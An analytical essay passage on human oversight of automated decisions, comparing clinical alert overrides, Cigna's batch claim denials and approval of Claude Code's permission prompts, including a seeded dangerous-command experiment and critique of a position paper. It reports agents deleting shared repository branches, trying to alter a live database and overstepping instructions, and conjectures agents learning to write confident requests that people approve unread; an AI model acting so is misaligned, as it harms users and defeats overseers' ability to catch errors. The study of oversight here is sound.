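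People usually blame high override rates on "alert fatigue". Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, separated two ideas behind the term. In cognitive overload, clinicians get more information than they have the time or attention to sort through. In desensitisation, which is close to habituation, they respond less to an alert the longer they have seen it. Showing fewer uninformative alerts would address overload, and retiring old alerts or changing how they look would address desensitisation.

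The researchers used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate had almost no room to fall.

Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, for example 14% instead of 20%. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, which were reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had per year made no measurable difference. That counts against plain exhaustion as the explanation, though a yearly total is a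 poor measure of how tired someone was on a particular afternoon.

Ancker and colleagues interpret these results as support for overload. But they mainly compared clinicians with one another, so they did not show that the same person accepts a smaller share of reminders as the number rises. A time limit could also explain the pattern, even if clinicians were neither tired nor careless. If every clinician had time to act on only one reminder per visit, and chose the most useful, they would accept half of two reminders, a third of three and a quarter of four. The acceptance rate would fall by 33% with the third reminder and by 25% with the fourth, and the measured drop of 30% lies between these.

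Repeated reminders are also hard to interpret. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. A patient who refused a vaccine in March may well refuse it again in May, and the clinician would then be right to dismiss both reminders.

To test for desensitisation, the researchers tracked acceptance of six new reminders from the month each first appeared. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

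This is weak evidence against desensitisation. There were only six reminders, and the clinicians were already seeing thousands of similar messages a year, so they may have stopped responding to reminders before the new ones arrived. Monthly averages would also hide a decline within the first few days, which is when habituation to security warnings begins. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, though the doctors may have approached the most suitable patients first.

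Some more recent evidence comes from clinicians' own accounts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who got fewer than ten. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a chart for another reason. One participant said there was "no fatigue involved" with their system's alerts because staff didn't rely on them, which suggests that people can ignore alerts without being worn down by them.

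None of this identifies learned carelessness, exhaustion or loss of motivation. Ancker and colleagues did not measure how long clinicians looked at each alert, and nobody checked which overrides were mistakes. They suggest showing the same reminder less often for the same patient, which makes sense whichever explanation is right.

### Claim denials at Cigna

*How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes a much faster queue at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Software called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") compared each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that Cigna did not consider acceptable. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches without seeing the patients' records, so approving the software's output meant refusing to pay a claim.

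According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Rucker and colleagues report that one doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. That would have taken 20 hours at the average speed, but 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, at two minutes per claim.

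In Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a former Cigna doctor says "We literally click and submit" and gives an even lower figure of ten seconds for 50 claims, or 0.2 seconds each.

Learned carelessness would mean that doctors once checked claims and gradually stopped. The published figures do not show whether this happened, because they cover two months and include no earlier period for comparison. The system let doctors deny a claim without opening the file, so a rested and conscientious doctor who used it as designed could have produced the same times. Such a doctor lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, because the screen showed nothing independent of the software's verdict.

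The doctors also had little chance to learn from mistakes. Former employees told Rucker and colleagues that Cigna knew many patients would pay the bill rather than go to the trouble of appealing. A wrong denial that nobody appeals looks like a correct one. Learned carelessness should develop most easily under these conditions, but whether it did is unknown.

We also don't know how many denials were wrong. ProPublica reports that Rodgers, a member of Congress, wrote to Cigna about a different kind of decision, requests for approval before treatment. About 80% of certain denials of those requests were later overturned. Rodgers argued that if these figures were "at all illustrative" of Cigna's commercial business, patients were probably paying for care that their insurance should have covered. But people tend to appeal the denials they think are wrong, so the reversal rate among appeals can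 be far higher than the error rate among all denials.

Customers sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that it had rejected insurance claims without the individual review that California law requires. Judge Dale Drozd agreed with Cigna that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, and he rejected some other legal claims as filed too late (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). The rest of the case continues under a ruling of 31 March 2025 (NFP, *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, 2025).

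The two sides agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August to drop another plaintiff, leaving two. Later that month, they asked the court for more time in a second *Joint Stipulation*. They were still questioning witnesses, and the court had not yet decided whether the two plaintiffs could represent other customers. The case may eventually reveal how the doctors worked before PxDx and what they could see on their screens.

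### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, originally asked users for permission by default before changing files or running most commands. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both articles promote a mode in which an AI classifier decides on most actions instead of the user, so the company had an interest in showing that people approve carelessly.

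A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It bases its suspicion partly on a comparison with plans, the outlines that the agent sometimes presents before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They may well read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a request to list the files in a folder, and some users may reject a plan just to ask for a small change.

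The 97% approval rate also leaves out the prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that amounts to a seeded-error test, hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

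Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest decline measured among people approving an AI agent's actions. The cause could be habituation to prompts that look alike, learned carelessness after fifty harmless approvals, tiredness, or boredom among testers working on someone else's project.

Part of the decline may also come from differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts and so tended to see the command later, they would have lowered the late figure even if nobody's attention had slipped.

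Most of the failures had little to do with the decline. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 179 would have refused it instead of 143, preventing about 36 of the 910 misses. The other misses need an explanation that already applies early in a session, such as habits the testers brought with them, too little knowledge to recognise the danger, or indifference to what happens in a test environment. Without a figure for how often testers refused safe commands, it's also impossible to calculate their sensitivity.

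Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. An AI model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

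The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic says the classifier is not a substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

Another approach is to ask for approval less often. A sandbox limits which files an agent can change and which servers it can contact, and the agent can work freely within those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use, which would leave 16 of every 100. If three of the original 100 should be refused and all three were among the 16, the share of bad requests would rise from 3% to almost 19%. People are less likely to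 miss an error when errors are common, so this could help more than the lighter workload alone. But Anthropic counted only the prompts and did not test whether users read the remaining ones more carefully.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Claude Code users also change how they work over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Taken alone, this looks like learned carelessness.

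But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Someone who had simply stopped caring should interrupt no more often than before.

The two changes make sense together if experienced users have changed how they supervise. A new user who approves every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches what it does and steps in when something looks wrong. This could be the better method, because the user sees how a series of actions fits together instead of judging each command separately. Mistakes can also usually be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible.

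However, watching can't replace approval for those few actions, because a user who interrupts five seconds later may be too late. Anthropic's internal incident log records an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to alter a live database.

The rise in interruptions may also not reflect more careful supervision, because users interrupt for other reasons too. When Anthropic had its AI model classify a large sample of interruptions, 32% were to give the agent missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users' additional interruptions were mostly of the last two kinds, they would reflect impatience or convenience more than vigilance.

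Turns may also differ in length. Suppose a new user's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain 20. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, the new user steps in once per 100 actions and the experienced user about once per 220. The experienced user would then interrupt a larger share of turns but intervene less often per action. The Decoder, an AI news site, takes the more sceptical view that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

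Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The product's default settings also steer new users towards approving each action, so part of the shift may come from people discovering the settings. And people who reach 750 sessions kept using the agent because it worked well enough for them, so they may have differed from other users at the start.

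People can also reasonably rely more on an agent as it improves, because each check becomes less likely to find an error. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff reduced their interventions from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

To tell whether users have changed how they supervise or are growing careless, researchers would need to know when they interrupt. Researchers could plant mistakes in some of the agent's runs in a safe environment. Users who are supervising should interrupt those runs more often than the faultless ones, and soon enough to prevent harm, while careless users would interrupt both equally often. Researchers would also need to record what users do after each run, since someone who never interrupts may still read every changed line before using the code.

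This change of method may not carry over to other review work. Programmers can run a program to see whether it works, and can usually go back to an earlier version, but an employment adviser who approves a batch of placements can't run a test to find the wrong ones.

### What speed can prove

A very short review time can prove that nobody checked. No doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if a doctor really spent that long on a claim, they approved the denial without reading the file. The time doesn't show why they didn't read it. They may have grown careless, lost interest or been too tired, but they may also have had a quota to meet or no file to open.

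Even concluding that nobody checked requires the time spent on each item, because an average doesn't show how reviewers divided their time. A doctor who studies one claim for a minute and approves 49 others instantly also averages 1.2 seconds per claim. Checking a sample like this could be a sensible way to monitor a system, though it would not give every patient an individual review. The former doctor's account of 50 claims in ten seconds rules out this pattern for that doctor, but not for the others.

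Inferring a psychological state from speed would require comparing the same doctors at different times or under different conditions, such as early and late in a shift or with and without a quota. The published records do not allow this comparison.

| Queue | Volume | Time per item | Measured difference | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders in primary care | 1.27 million, for 112 clinicians | Not measured | 30% lower acceptance for each extra reminder per visit | Overload, limited time, sensible selection |
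| Cigna denials | Over 300,000 in two months | 1.2 seconds on average | None, for lack of an earlier period | Design of the system, workload, any of the three states |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers | One for each of 1,053 testers | Not published | Refusals of about 17% early and 5% after 50 or more prompts | Habituation, any of the three states, differences between testers |
| Everyday use of Claude Code | Not published for this comparison | Not published | Sessions without approval up from 20% to over 40%, interrupted turns up from 5% to 9% | New method of supervision, harder tasks, learned carelessness |

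A slow approval doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the command either. A reviewer who takes three minutes to approve a command may have read it carefully or may have been away from the screen.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a much stronger claim than these records support. They argue in a position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities oversight requires. Beyond a decline in attention over an afternoon, they expect people to lose critical thinking, knowledge of their field and awareness of what the agent is doing, leaving them least able to step in when it matters most.

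The evidence they cite for the different parts of this argument varies a great deal.

| Claim | Main evidence cited | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompts make users stop paying attention | Anthropic's article with the 93% acceptance rate, a website on coding patterns with no named author, research on operators of unmanned vehicles | An approval rate without a measured decline, assertion, and analogy |
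| Acceptance rates shift with fatigue | The clinical records that Ancker and colleagues analysed | Measured responses to alerts, but no measurement of fatigue |
| Using AI weakens people's skills | Doctors' detection rates in colonoscopy, brain activity in people who write essays with AI | Measurements of other tasks, not of approvals |
| Overseers struggle to stay engaged | A programmer's blog post, an anonymous Reddit post, a doctor's newsletter | Self-report |
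| Better automation leaves people less prepared to step in | Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" | Analogy with earlier kinds of automation |
| Careless approvals could train agents that are harder to oversee | Research on AI models that flatter users or conceal failures | Conjecture |

In the clinical records in the second row, lower acceptance was associated with more reminders and repeats, not with more patients or visits, so it may have had nothing to do with fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues stretch this result when they cite the records in proposing to track how acceptance changes with fatigue.

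The colonoscopy result is the strongest measured evidence of skill loss, since doctors who had started using AI then found fewer growths when they worked without it. But they had used AI to help them do their own work, not to approve an agent's finished work. People who only approve might lose more skill because they practise even less, or might lose little because they still have to judge many examples. Essay writing is even less like approval work, because the writers were not overseeing anything.

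The self-reports are useful descriptions of the work. One programmer calls the process "stultifying", and a Reddit user complains of having to "babysit the outputs". But people who find approval work tolerable are less likely to write about it, so these posts can't show how common the experience is. A bored reviewer also hasn't necessarily become worse at finding errors.

Anthropic's experiment with the testers, which Mitchell and colleagues do not cite, supports their thesis better than most of the figures they use. The testers approved actual commands from an agent, and they caught fewer dangerous ones after many prompts. This supports only part of the thesis, because it does not show that oversight degrades ability. A tester who approves a dangerous command after 50 prompts may still be able to recognise it, and might do so the next morning or for a reward. Showing a loss of ability would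 require testing the same people before and after months of approving, on tasks they do without the agent, and comparing them with people who did other work.

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions, often in the middle of a long plan. This makes agents harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The experienced Claude Code users did change how they supervised the agent, though nobody has shown that they catch more of its mistakes.

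The practical proposals from Mitchell and colleagues don't depend on their whole thesis. Planting known errors, for example, would show whether overseers miss them, whatever the reason. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff. They also warn that people may start working to score well on the measure.

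The conjecture about training deserves attention even without direct evidence, because developers often use people's reactions to evaluate and improve their agents. If a developer counted each approval as a sign that the agent had acted well, the agent could learn to write short, confident requests that people accept without reading. In Anthropic's experiment, a developer who counted approvals this way would have recorded 910 dangerous commands as successes.
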